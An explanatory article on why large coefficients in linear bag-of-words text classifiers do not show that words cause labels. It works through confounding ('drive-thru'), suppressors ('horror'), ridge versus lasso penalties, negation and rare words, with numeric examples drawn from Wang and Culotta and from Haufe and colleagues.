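# Do words with large classifier coefficients cause the label? Telling predictive weight from causal influence in linear text models

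## What a coefficient measures and what "cause the label" can mean

A text classifier is a program that labels pieces of writing, such as a film review as positive or negative, or an online comment as toxic or harmless. A linear text classifier chooses the label by adding up one number per word. These numbers, called coefficients, come from fitting the classifier to texts that already have labels. The words with the largest coefficients look like the reasons for the label, but they only sometimes are. Researchers ran most of the foundational experiments on how to identify the words that cause the label from 2017 to 2022, and the work has continued into 2026.

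Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted such a classifier to sentences from film reviews and plotted eight words with large coefficients. "Enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg" counted towards a positive label, and "boring", "failure", "heavy" and "seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films) counted towards a negative one. The first two words in each list express a judgement, while the last two only tend to appear alongside judgements. For example, many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so his name appears in good reviews, but adding it to a sentence does not make the sentence favourable. The size of the coefficient does not separate the words that express a judgement from those that don't, since "seagal" had a larger coefficient, ignoring the sign, than "failure".

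### From words to a score

The classifier in that experiment was a bag-of-words model: its only input is which words a text contains, or how often, without their order. "The plot is good, the acting is not" and "The plot is not good, the acting is" are the same bag. Logistic regression, the usual linear method for such input, computes a score

z = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

where each x is the count of one word (or 1 if the word is present and 0 if not), each θ is that word's coefficient, and b is the intercept, a constant added for every text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, then turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The classifier outputs "positive" when p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above 0.

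The score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), or log-odds for short. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. One more occurrence of a word, with every other word left alone, adds θ to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e to the power θ; as the derivation in *Interpretation of the logistic regression coefficients* shows, all the other terms cancel. Statisticians call this multiplier the odds ratio. (Jurafsky and Martin use that name for p/(1 − p) itself, which most people would call the odds.)

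*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reports a coefficient of −1.41 for "free" in reviews of Kindle books. Since e⁻¹·⁴¹ is about 0.24, one "free" cuts the predicted odds of a positive label to roughly a quarter. This lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, or from 90% to 69%, depending on the rest of the review. The same coefficient can therefore change the probability by different numbers of percentage points.

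A coefficient describes how a word relates to the label when every other word in the model is held fixed. The scikit-learn documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* contrasts this conditional relation with the marginal one seen by plotting a feature against the target. A word may be common in positive texts and still get a small or even negative coefficient, because other words in the model already account for the association.

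The three-word review "Really good movie" shows how coefficients add up to a score. In Wang and Culotta's film data, "good" had a coefficient of +0.231 and "movie" one of −0.236, apparently because reviewers who wrote "film" tended to give high ratings and reviewers who wrote "movie" low ones. "Good" multiplies the odds of a positive label by 1.26 and "movie" multiplies them by 0.79, so together they lower the odds very slightly. The rest of the score comes from "really" and the intercept, for which Wang and Culotta give no values, and the classifier called the review negative. It made a similar mistake on "The dubbing was as good as I have seen", where "dubbing" had a coefficient of −0.472. After Wang and Culotta added training sentences with reversed wording and reversed labels, the coefficients changed although the words' meanings had not. "Good" rose to +0.714, "movie" rose to +0.028,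 and the classifier got both reviews right.

### What the coefficient settles

The claim that a word causes the label can mean at least three things: that the word changes the model's output, that it changes the label a reader would assign to the text, or that it is related to the opinion behind a star rating, which the writer held before anyone read the text. People who discuss coefficients switch between these meanings without saying so, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

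The coefficients of a linear classifier already determine how deleting a word changes the model's output. If a Kindle review contains "free" once, deleting the word raises the score by 1.41, whatever else the review contains. The predicted label flips exactly when the original score was between −1.41 and 0. Deleting the word and rerunning the classifier therefore only recovers the coefficient. It doesn't show whether the word affects the actual label, because nobody has read the shortened review and no reviewer has reconsidered the stars.

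More elaborate explanation tools have the same limit. One popular family uses Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among players, here the model's features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for a linear model when the method intervenes on the model's inputs. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. If "free" occurred in 3% of reviews, its attribution would be −1.41 × 0.97 ≈ −1.37 in a review containing it and +0.04 in a review without it. A bar chart of such values contains only the coefficients and the word frequencies, though it can look like new evidence about a particular review.

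In a neural network, a word's contribution depends on the words around it, so the tester does learn something about the network by deleting a word. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, then tests which of them the classifier relies on, since it may use only some. With a bag-of-words model, one can do much of that second step for individual words by reading the coefficients. In both cases the result concerns the classifier. Feder, Keith and colleagues' survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) accordingly separates research that uses text to help estimate effects in the world from research that uses causal reasoning to make language-processing systems more robust and easier to interpret.

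### The label a reader would give

In *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, Paul (2017) proposed a thought experiment for what it could mean that a word causes the label. A person who understands bags of words is given the bag from a restaurant review. If someone adds "terrible" to the bag, a person who had judged the review neutral or even positive might now judge it negative. It is hard to think of a bag for which adding "drive-thru" would change the judgment. Yet in a collection where fast-food restaurants have lower ratings than other restaurants, "drive-thru" will correlate with negative labels. A starker example comes from Paul's data on reviews of doctors, where "said" correlated more strongly with a negative label than "horrible" did, because patients tended to use "said" when recounting practical matters such as dealings with office staff, and those accounts were mostly complaints.

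The experiment depends on what the imagined person is asked to do. Someone guessing how many stars the writer gave, who knows that fast food scores badly, would be right to lower the guess on finding "drive-thru" in an otherwise uninformative bag of words, but the word should not change the answer of someone judging what the text expresses. Paul needs the second task, and concedes that most real documents will not allow a clean reading of a word "causing" a change. Researchers also disagree about whether single words can be causes at all, since context can so easily reverse their meaning.

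Wang and Culotta ask how likely the label is to change if another word replaces the one in question, all else being equal. Replacing a causal word should change the label, while replacing a non-causal word, which many papers call spurious, should not, even though the word correlates with the label. *When do Words Matter?* (2018) had already treated a narrower version of this question as an estimation problem: how much does changing one word in a particular sentence alter the way readers perceive that sentence?

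Statisticians describe all of this with potential outcomes. For any text and any word there are two: Y(1), the label that the text would get with the word in it, and Y(0), the label that the same text would get without it. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is its mean over texts:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The vocabulary comes from medical trials. In Paul's translation the document is the patient, the word is the treatment and the class label is the outcome. Take a sentence from Wang and Culotta's Kindle data, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", and count a positive label as 1 and a negative one as 0. With "interesting" in place of "boring" the label goes from 0 to 1, so the effect of having "boring" there is −1. Without "free" the label stays at 0, so the effect of "free" is 0. The coefficient of "free" is still −1.41. (The two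 numbers are also on different scales, since an effect defined in this way is a difference in labels and a coefficient is a difference in log-odds.)

A word's average effect can hide differences between contexts. "Joke" is harmless in praise of a funny writer but damning in "This movie is a joke", an example Wang and Culotta use to argue against fixed lists of sentiment words. For such cases, Feder and colleagues define a conditional average treatment effect, which is the same mean taken within a subgroup of texts. For "joke", the subgroup could be reviews of comedies. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) also separates the effect of a property the writer intended from the effect of the property the reader perceived, since sarcasm can make the two differ.

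All of these quantities are hard to estimate because a dataset holds only one of the two outcomes for each text. It has the label of a review containing "free", but not the label the same review would have had without that word. Doctors address this by assigning treatments at random, so that treated and untreated patients are alike on average. But as Paul points out, nobody can randomly assign words to reviews that people have already written. We can instead compare reviews that contain the word with reviews that don't, but the estimate will be biased if something else, called a confounder, influences both the words and the label.

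The difference in positive rates between reviews with and without a word can be far from the word's treatment effect. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviews of fast-food restaurants are positive, that 80 of 100 reviews of other restaurants are positive, and that "drive-thru" makes no difference to the label within either group. The word occurs in 50 of the fast-food reviews and 10 of the others. Among the 60 reviews with the word, 15 + 8 = 23 are positive, or 38%. Among the 140 without it, 15 + 72 = 87 are positive, or 62%. The gap is 24 percentage points even though the treatment effect is zero, because the type of restaurant confounds the comparison.

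Confounding can bias an estimated effect in either direction. Feder and colleagues imagine an online forum that wants to know whether showing a female icon beside a post reduces the number of "likes". The icon will look harmful if posts with it are more often about topics that the forum's wider audience ignores, but it will look helpful if the male icon is the default and only experienced users, whose posts are more popular anyway, change it. The raw correlation is compatible with either explanation, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the forum.

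Logistic regression compares texts while holding the other words fixed, which adjusts for restaurant type only as far as those words capture it. scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* warns users to look for unobserved confounders whenever they interpret a coefficient or a change in predictions after altering a feature. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) conclude in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that even methods built to estimate causal effects give a biased estimate for the part of the text under study when they represent the rest poorly.

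### The opinion behind the stars

So far the label has been something that a reader assigns after reading the text. This is accurate for many datasets, such as the toxic comments that Wang and Culotta used, where up to ten human raters labeled each comment. Star ratings are different because the reviewer watches a film, forms a view of it, and then produces both the stars and the text. If an editor later changed a word in the review, the stars would stay the same. By this standard, neither "terrible" nor "Spielberg" has any effect on the rating.

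*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory around this difference. In its example of text causing a label, the label is the number of "helpful" votes that customers give a product review after reading it. In its example of the reverse, the label is a film's star rating, and the writer's opinion causes the text. The paper shows that training a classifier to ignore an irrelevant attribute requires different methods for the two structures, and that the method suited to one may fail on the other or discard useful information.

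In ratings data, "wonderful" is an effect of the opinion, while "Spielberg" names something that existed before the opinion and may well have shaped it, since a good director can make a better film. This more or less reverses the order in which a reader would rank the two words as causes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, writes that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors' identities, though not independent of them. This is convincing as a claim about what the review expresses, but it would be a strange claim about whether people enjoyed the film.

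The opinion may not always come first. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes reviewers who choose a rating and then justify it, reviewers who arrive at a rating by writing out the pros and cons, and annotators who infer the writer's rating from the text. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart in existing data by scoring the sentiment of every sentence in a review. If the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they took the writing to have led to the rating. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they took the rating to have come first, following psychological work on how people remember experiences. By this measure, the review led to the rating in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696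 app reviews.

These shares are weak evidence about any single review. The researchers could not ask the reviewers what they had done, and a reviewer who had already formed a balanced opinion could also write a text whose average sentiment matches the star rating. Still, the shares make it hard to assume a single causal direction for a whole dataset.

Research on the opinion itself has to study what a word stands for rather than the word itself. Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026), in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, used 677,210 reviews of 83,795 American schools to estimate how much factors such as bullying or the quality of the administration affect a school's average rating. The unit of analysis is the school, not the text, and keywords in the reviews serve as a proxy for conditions there. For bullying, a school counts as treated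 if its reviews mention the topic; the researchers then set those reviews aside and use the remaining ones to adjust for other differences between schools. They found that perceptions of the administration and of academic performance were significant drivers of ratings. The estimates depend on how well the remaining reviews reflect factors such as family wealth, which the researchers name as a possible hidden reason for the high ratings of schools praised for their teaching. The estimates also do not measure whether the word "bullying" in a given review would change a reader's label.

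Star ratings can still stand in for readers' labels for some text, such as single sentences that contain a sentiment keyword. Wang and Culotta extracted sentences of this kind from Kindle reviews and gave each one the label of its review. They checked 500 of the sentences by hand and found the label correct for 484. The substitution needs more care for words that name people, genres or products.

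### Where the difference matters

A classifier that relies on non-causal words can be highly accurate as long as new texts come from the same source as the training texts and the old correlations persist. If those correlations change, its accuracy can fall. For example, if Spielberg makes a bad film, his name will push its reviews towards the wrong label. A word that sounds like praise can do the same. According to *CausalSent* (2025), an IMDB review that contains "love" has an 18.4% higher chance of being positive, but "I wanted to love this film" begins a complaint. When people made small edits to reviews to reverse their labels, the logistic regression in Wang and Culotta's second study lost between 10.6 and 37.4 percentage points of accuracy. On Kindle sentences, its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 51.4%, which is close to chance. Part of that loss reflects causal words, such as "good", whose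 coefficients were too small, as well as non-causal words whose coefficients were too large.

Some non-causal words refer to groups of people, and the errors they cause are unfair to those groups. Jurafsky and Martin cite research showing that widely used toxicity classifiers flagged harmless sentences because they mentioned women, blind people or gay people. Online comments about a group often contain abuse, so the group's name correlates with toxicity even though the name itself isn't toxic. The problem also appears in less obvious data. *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (2020) reports that a standard selection method, applied to film reviews, picked "woman" as one of its top five negative words.

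The remaining reason is that people use the list for different purposes. Jurafsky and Martin describe using logistic regression to explain a classifier's decision and to test hypotheses, for example that negative film reviews discuss the cinematography more often. An explanation of a decision should include the non-causal words that contributed to it. "Movie" pulled "Really good movie" towards the negative side, so leaving it out because it is not a negative word would misdescribe the classifier. To test a hypothesis about reviews, the analyst has to control for confounders such as the genre, the year of the film and the length of the review, and even then has established only an association.

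Chen and colleagues tested how far these purposes diverge, using data other than text. In one experiment, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default, and the researchers used two kinds of Shapley value to decide which of a borrower's features to change first. The predicted risk fell much faster with values that follow the coefficients than with values that also credit correlated features, some of which the model may not use at all. The first kind is therefore more useful to a rejected applicant who wants a different decision from the bank's model. In the other experiment, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on only 40 of them, chosen at random. The values that spread credit among correlated genes recovered more of the true causes, because the sparse linear model had kept some genes and dropped others that carried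 nearly the same information. A true cause can therefore have a coefficient of zero. Coefficients can understate the importance of words too. In Wang and Culotta's film data, "good" was far down the list of coefficients at +0.231, though few readers would doubt that it is praise.

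## Why fitting a linear model gives weight to words that do not matter

Training a logistic regression means searching for the coefficients that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each training text has a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text's actual label. This loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The fitting procedure adjusts the coefficients until the total loss stops falling. A word gets a nonzero coefficient whenever that lowers the total, given the other words in the model, whether or not the word influences the label.

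### Confounding: "drive-thru" and the type of restaurant

A larger version of the restaurant example has 1,000 reviews of fast-food restaurants, 20% of them positive, and 1,000 reviews of other restaurants, 80% of them positive. "Drive-thru" occurs in 50% of the fast-food reviews and 2% of the others. Within each type of restaurant, it is equally common in positive and negative reviews.

| Reviews | Positive | Negative |
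|---|---|---|
| Fast food, with "drive-thru" | 100 | 400 |
| Fast food, without "drive-thru" | 100 | 400 |
| Other, with "drive-thru" | 16 | 4 |
| Other, without "drive-thru" | 784 | 196 |

If "drive-thru" is the only word in the model, its coefficient is the log-odds of a positive label for reviews with the word minus the log-odds for reviews without it. Of the 520 reviews with the word, 116 are positive, so their log-odds are ln(116/404) = −1.25. For the other 1,480 reviews, the log-odds are ln(884/596) = +0.39. The coefficient is therefore −1.64, which means the odds of a positive label are about a fifth as high for reviews with the word. Yet the table shows no effect of the word within either type of restaurant.

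If we add a feature that equals 1 for fast-food reviews and 0 for all others, it gets a coefficient of −2.77, the full difference in log-odds between the two types, and the coefficient of "drive-thru" drops to zero. Logistic regression can therefore remove confounding without causal information, as long as the confounder is one of its features.

A bag-of-words model rarely has a feature for the type of restaurant, but it has words that hint at the type. Suppose that "burger" occurs in 80% of the fast-food reviews and 10% of the others, and that within each type it is independent of the opinion and of "drive-thru". Among reviews that contain "burger", the log-odds are −1.37 with "drive-thru" and −0.76 without it, a gap of −0.61. Among reviews without "burger", they are −0.89 and +1.04, a gap of −1.93. The second gap is wider because "drive-thru" changes the probability that a review is about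 fast food more when "burger" is missing. Among reviews without "burger", 100 of the 118 with "drive-thru" are about fast food, compared with 100 of the 982 without it.

A logistic regression with both words can give "drive-thru" only one coefficient, and the best fit is −1.11. Adding "burger" removes only about a third of the original −1.64. "Burger" gets −1.53, although it has no effect on the label either.

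Real reviews contain many more hints about the type of restaurant, such as "fries", "waiter" and "reservation". Together they might identify it so well that little confounding remains, but we can't tell from the coefficients alone how much. Confounding may also explain the negative coefficient of "free" in Wang and Culotta's Kindle data, perhaps because people try free books that they would never have paid for and like them less.

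### Suppression: how "horror" gets a coefficient

A confounded word is at least associated with the label in the raw data. Some words get large coefficients without even that. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s, which shows which of two tasks a person is doing, mixed with a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

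x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best linear classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights, (1, −1), are equally large, although the second sensor carries no information about the task. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another feature. In another example from the same paper, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one, so ranking the sensors by weight would put the uninformative one first. The informative sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the task, the uninformative one 0.04, and the best combination 0.92.

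Words can do the same. In a review of a comedy, "dark" is usually a complaint, but in a review of a horror film it often just describes the film. The following invented counts cover 1,000 reviews of horror films, all of which contain the word "horror", and 1,000 reviews of other films, none of which do.

| Reviews | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Horror, with "dark" | 300 | 450 |
| Horror, without "dark" | 200 | 50 |
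| Other films, with "dark" | 50 | 200 |
| Other films, without "dark" | 450 | 300 |

Half of the horror reviews are positive and so are half of the others, so "horror" on its own has a coefficient of zero. "Dark" on its own has a coefficient of −1.24. In a model with both words, "dark" has a coefficient of −1.79, because it divides the odds of a positive label by six in both genres, and "horror" has a coefficient of +0.98, which multiplies the odds by 2.67. The "horror" coefficient corrects for "dark" and is not evidence that people enjoy horror films. "Dark" is so common in horror reviews that it is a weaker sign of a complaint there, and the "horror" coefficient offsets part of the penalty for it. The same increase applies to horror reviews without "dark", because the absence of such a common word is a stronger sign that the review is positive.

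Confounding and suppression have different causal structures. In the restaurant example, the type of restaurant influences both the word and the label. In the film example, the genre and the reviewer's opinion are unrelated, but both influence whether the reviewer writes "dark", which makes the word a collider, a variable with two causes. Among reviews that contain "dark", those of horror films are less likely to be complaints, because the genre already explains the word. Holding "dark" fixed therefore creates an association between genre and opinion that is absent from the full set of reviews, and a regression coefficient always measures a word's association with the label while the other words are held fixed.

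Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in the simulation. These assumptions imply that, given both measurements, the log-odds of diabetes rise by 0.4 for each unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 for each unit of carbohydrate. Someone who read these coefficients as causal effects would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

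### A repair that removes suppressors and keeps Spielberg

Haufe and colleagues proposed a repair for linear models. Instead of reading the weights, one computes the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

aⱼ ∝ Cov(xⱼ, output)

They call the result an activation pattern. In the two-sensor example, the model's output is s. The first sensor's covariance with that output is the variance of s, and the second sensor's is zero because the heartbeat is unrelated to the task. The weights (1, −1) therefore become a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

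For the film reviews, computing each word's covariance with the classifier's predicted probability across all reviews gives −0.075 for "dark" and exactly zero for "horror". These values equal the words' covariances with the labels, because fitting an unpenalized logistic regression with an intercept forces the two to match. With the log-odds score as the output, the match is only approximate, and the covariances are −0.33 for "dark" and +0.02 for "horror". *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which applies the pattern inside neural networks, shows that for two classes the pattern reduces to the difference between the class averages. "Dark" occurs in 35% of the positive reviews and 65% of the negative ones, while "horror" occurs in 50% of each.

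The repair therefore amounts to examining one word at a time, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, which is also its weakness. "Spielberg" is more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, so its covariance with the output is positive and it stays on the list. The pattern can even bring back a word that the regression had correctly excluded. In the restaurant model with a perfect marker of fast food, "drive-thru" had a coefficient of zero. Its covariance with the predicted probability is −0.072, because most reviews that contain it are fast-food reviews with a low predicted probability. By this measure, "drive-thru" looks almost as negative as "dark".

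Computing both the coefficient and the covariance for every word is therefore useful. If a word has a large coefficient but a covariance near zero, it is probably a suppressor. A word with a sizeable covariance but a coefficient near zero is probably a proxy for something else already in the model. "Spielberg" may well score high on both, and then neither number would show that it doesn't cause the label.

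One could also compute each word's covariance with the labels, without using the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, advise against this when the aim is to explain a model, because the labels describe the task, not the model's behavior. Covariance with the labels differs from covariance with the model's predictions when a penalty or a poor fit moves the predictions away from the labels.

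### Explanation tools and suppressors

Many people would reach for an explanation tool rather than compute covariances by hand. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the popular tools do with a suppressor. They used a two-feature problem like the one with the sensors, in which the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best classifier's weights then have the ratio

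w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

so the suppressor has zero weight only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can have more weight than the informative feature. Removing the suppressor raises the squared error by an amount proportional to c², and randomly shuffling its values raises the error by twice as much. Both tests therefore rate it as important whenever c is not zero. The researchers proved the same for partial dependence plots, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and the usual forms of SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values.

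The activation pattern and a few other methods give the suppressor exactly zero importance. One of them, the M-plot, averages the model's output over the examples that share a given value of the feature. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of these methods to their use of the correlations in the training data, while most of the others use only the model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the version of SHAP that accounts for those correlations still gives the suppressor nonzero importance.

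A deletion test is right to credit a suppressor such as "horror", because the film classifier does predict worse without it. The mistake is to infer that "horror" is related to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The output x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it doesn't vary with the heartbeat, even though the heartbeat sensor has a weight of −1. Similarly, a large weight on a person's age may only remove the effect of age from another measurement, such as blood pressure. In a text classifier, then, a large coefficient on the name of a group is not enough to show that the predictions depend on the group. Showing that requires comparing the predictions for texts that mention the group with those for texts that don't.

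Work since 2025 has mostly extended the repair. Gjølbye and colleagues apply it to the simple linear models that tools such as LIME fit around a single prediction, so that it also works for non-linear classifiers. Clark, Wilming and colleagues extend it to models that add up a separate curve for each feature (*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, 2025). Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by transforming the features before training so that they were no longer correlated (*The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, 2026). They tested five transformations with 16 explanation methods on synthetic images. Three brought the explanations close to the quality they had on images without correlated noise, but the improvement varied widely between methods and models. Another drawback for text is that each transformed feature would blend many words.

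Martin and Haufe instead use causal knowledge. An ordinary Shapley value measures how much a feature changes the prediction when other features have their observed values. Their version measures how much it would change the prediction if someone had set those other features by intervention. This breaks the link between breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get no importance. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which is feasible for glucose, breakfast and diabetes but hard to imagine for a vocabulary of several thousand words.

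The distinction between confounded words and suppressors also matters for accuracy. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats after putting a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They scored the classifiers by the probability of ranking a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. Classifiers trained with the watermark on half of each animal's photographs, where it could only act as a suppressor, scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images. Removing a confounded word may therefore help on new data, while removing a suppressor usually lowers accuracy without any benefit. The proofs and experiments on suppressors concern simulated measurements, brain recordings,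 medical records and images, so they don't show how often a word near the top of a text classifier's list is a suppressor.

### Words that occur together

If "steven" and "spielberg" always appear together, the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose the pair should raise the score by 1.2. Coefficients of 1.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.6, or 3.2 and −2 all give the same predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, discuss several kinds of ambiguity in additive models, a wider family that includes linear models, and argue for restraint in calling such models interpretable.

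In practice a penalty settles the matter. Most software adds a term to the training cost that grows with the size of the coefficients, to stop the model from fitting accidents in the data. The two usual choices are

ridge (L2): (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)
lasso (L1): λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

where λ sets the strength. Ridge divides the weight equally between "steven" and "spielberg", because 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 is the smallest sum of squares for a total of 1.2. The lasso penalty is 1.2λ for every split without a negative coefficient, so the choice falls to small differences in the data or to details of the algorithm. When two words are nearly but not quite identical in their use, lasso tends to keep one and set the other to zero. A reader who looks only at coefficients above 1 would find neither word in the ridge model and quite possibly one of them in the lasso model.

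Ridge can also move weight from a causal word to a correlated word that has no effect. Suppose "waste" lowers a score by 1 and "money" has no effect, but their correlation is 0.9 because people write "a waste of money". In a least-squares model with both words scaled to the same variance and λ = 0.5, ridge gives −0.48 to "waste" and −0.31 to "money". Lasso gives −0.50 and 0, which is closer to the true effects of −1 and 0.

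Lasso does worse when writers express one complaint in several ways. Suppose that reviewers who find a film too long each write one of "tedious", "dull" or "overlong", that all of them also write "minutes", and that nobody else uses any of these words. A coefficient of −1 on each of the three complaints gives the same predictions as a single −1 on "minutes", but its lasso penalty is three times as large. Lasso therefore puts all the weight on "minutes". Ridge puts −0.75 on "minutes" and −0.25 on each complaint, which lowers each of these reviews' scores by 1 with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The effect would be weaker in real reviews, where "minutes" would also appear elsewhere, but the example shows how a common neutral word can get more weight than the rarer words that express the judgement.

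A short list of words from a lasso model is thus no more causal than a long one from a ridge model. Sparsity also doesn't remove suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that a sparse model may have to include them to reach the best accuracy.

### Lost context

A bag-of-words model uses the same coefficient for "good" in "good" and "not good". Suppose 300 reviews use the word without a negation, and 90% of them are positive. Another 100 say "not good", and 10% of them are positive. Reviews without "good" are evenly split. The word then occurs in 280 positive and 120 negative reviews, so its coefficient is ln(280/120) = 0.85 if it is the only feature. Without the negated uses, the coefficient would be 2.20. Negation may be one reason "good" had such a small coefficient in Wang and Culotta's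 film data.

Including "not" as a separate word doesn't capture negation well, because it adds the same amount to the score whatever it negates. It should lower the log-odds by 4.39 beside "good", from 2.20 to −2.20, and raise them by about as much beside "bad". If the two phrases are equally common, the best single coefficient for "not" is zero. If "not good" is more common, "not" gets a negative coefficient, which lowers the score for "not bad" when it should raise it.

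A word that reverses the meaning of its neighbours can be decisive in every sentence where it appears and still have no association with the label on its own. The covariance repair does not help with such words. Martin and Haufe raise this objection to all measures that consider one feature at a time, because these measures miss information that exists only in combinations of features.

Verbs cause similar trouble because their sentiment depends on their object. "Avoid this film" is a warning, but "the script manages to avoid every cliché" is praise, and so is "lacks the usual padding". The coefficient of "avoid" is a compromise between its positive and negative uses, weighted by how often each occurs in the training texts. It can change when the classifier is retrained on reviews from another site, even if every sentence still means the same thing.

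Intensifiers are neither positive nor negative on their own. In one of Wang and Culotta's classifiers, "incredibly" had a coefficient of −0.874, presumably because reviewers had often used it before unflattering adjectives. The classifier labeled "The story was incredibly interesting" negative. After Wang and Culotta added their sentences with reversed wording and labels to the training data, the coefficient moved to +0.029.

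A common remedy is to add pairs of neighbouring words as features, so that "not good" gets its own coefficient. This works when the negation is right next to the word, but not for "I wouldn't call any part of it good". It also makes the vocabulary much larger, because ten thousand words can form 100 million ordered pairs, and most of the pairs that do occur are rare.

### Coincidence among rare words

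Rare features can get large coefficients by chance. A collection might have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and 1,000 neutral words, each occurring in 16 reviews. For each word, the probability that at least 12 of its 16 reviews share the same label is 7.7%. If we fit a separate model to each word with no penalty, about 77 of the 1,000 words will therefore have a coefficient of at least ln(12/4) = 1.10 in absolute value. That is above the cut-off of 1.0 that Wang and Culotta used to select the top words in their sentence data.

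Weight on irrelevant words misleads people more when they read only a list of top words, because the list shows just the extremes of a vocabulary of thousands. A penalty on large coefficients reduces this weight, because a large coefficient on a word that occurs in few texts lowers the training loss only slightly, so even a modest penalty pulls the coefficient towards zero.

More data solves the problem for any given word. With ten times as many reviews, the same neutral word would occur in about 160 of them, and 120 or more would need to share a label to produce a coefficient of 1.10. The chance of that is less than one in a billion. But larger collections also bring in new rare words, so it makes sense to leave out words below some minimum count regardless of how much text there is.

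### Why more data or a stronger penalty does not fix the rest

The coefficient for "drive-thru" depends only on proportions, so more reviews in the same proportions would narrow its confidence interval without changing the coefficient. The 95% interval runs from about −1.87 to −1.41 with 2,000 reviews and from −1.67 to −1.62 with 200,000, but the word's effect within each type of restaurant is still zero. The +0.98 for "horror" and the 0.85 for "good" would not change either, for the same reason. More data can help separate words that usually occur together, but not words that always do. It also reduces the influence of a fixed penalty, and the coefficients then approach associations that may themselves be confounded.

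Wang and Culotta tested whether a different penalty would help in the appendix to their second study. They trained logistic regressions on the original texts with five strengths of the ridge penalty and measured accuracy on texts that people had edited to reverse the label. They varied C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, from 0.01 (the strongest penalty) to 100 (the weakest). Their main experiments correspond to C = 1.

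| C | Edited film reviews | Edited film sentences | Edited Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.8% | 55.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.1 | 60.5% | 59.5% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 60.5% | 51.4% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 59.8% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 61.1% | 57.3% | 52.0% |

The largest improvement over C = 1 was two percentage points, or 10 of the 500 Kindle sentences, which could easily be chance. The same change in C lowered accuracy on the unedited Kindle sentences from 88.8% to 85.6%. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy the most, to below 50% on the edited Kindle sentences.

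According to Wang and Culotta, many non-causal words correlate so strongly with the label that the penalty cannot shrink their coefficients enough. The penalty probably adds to the problem because it depends on the size of a coefficient and not on the reason for it, so the coefficients that shrink least belong to words that lower the training loss in many texts. "Movie" can do that in thousands of reviews, compared with only a few for "masterpiece".

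## Choosing a criterion for a causal word

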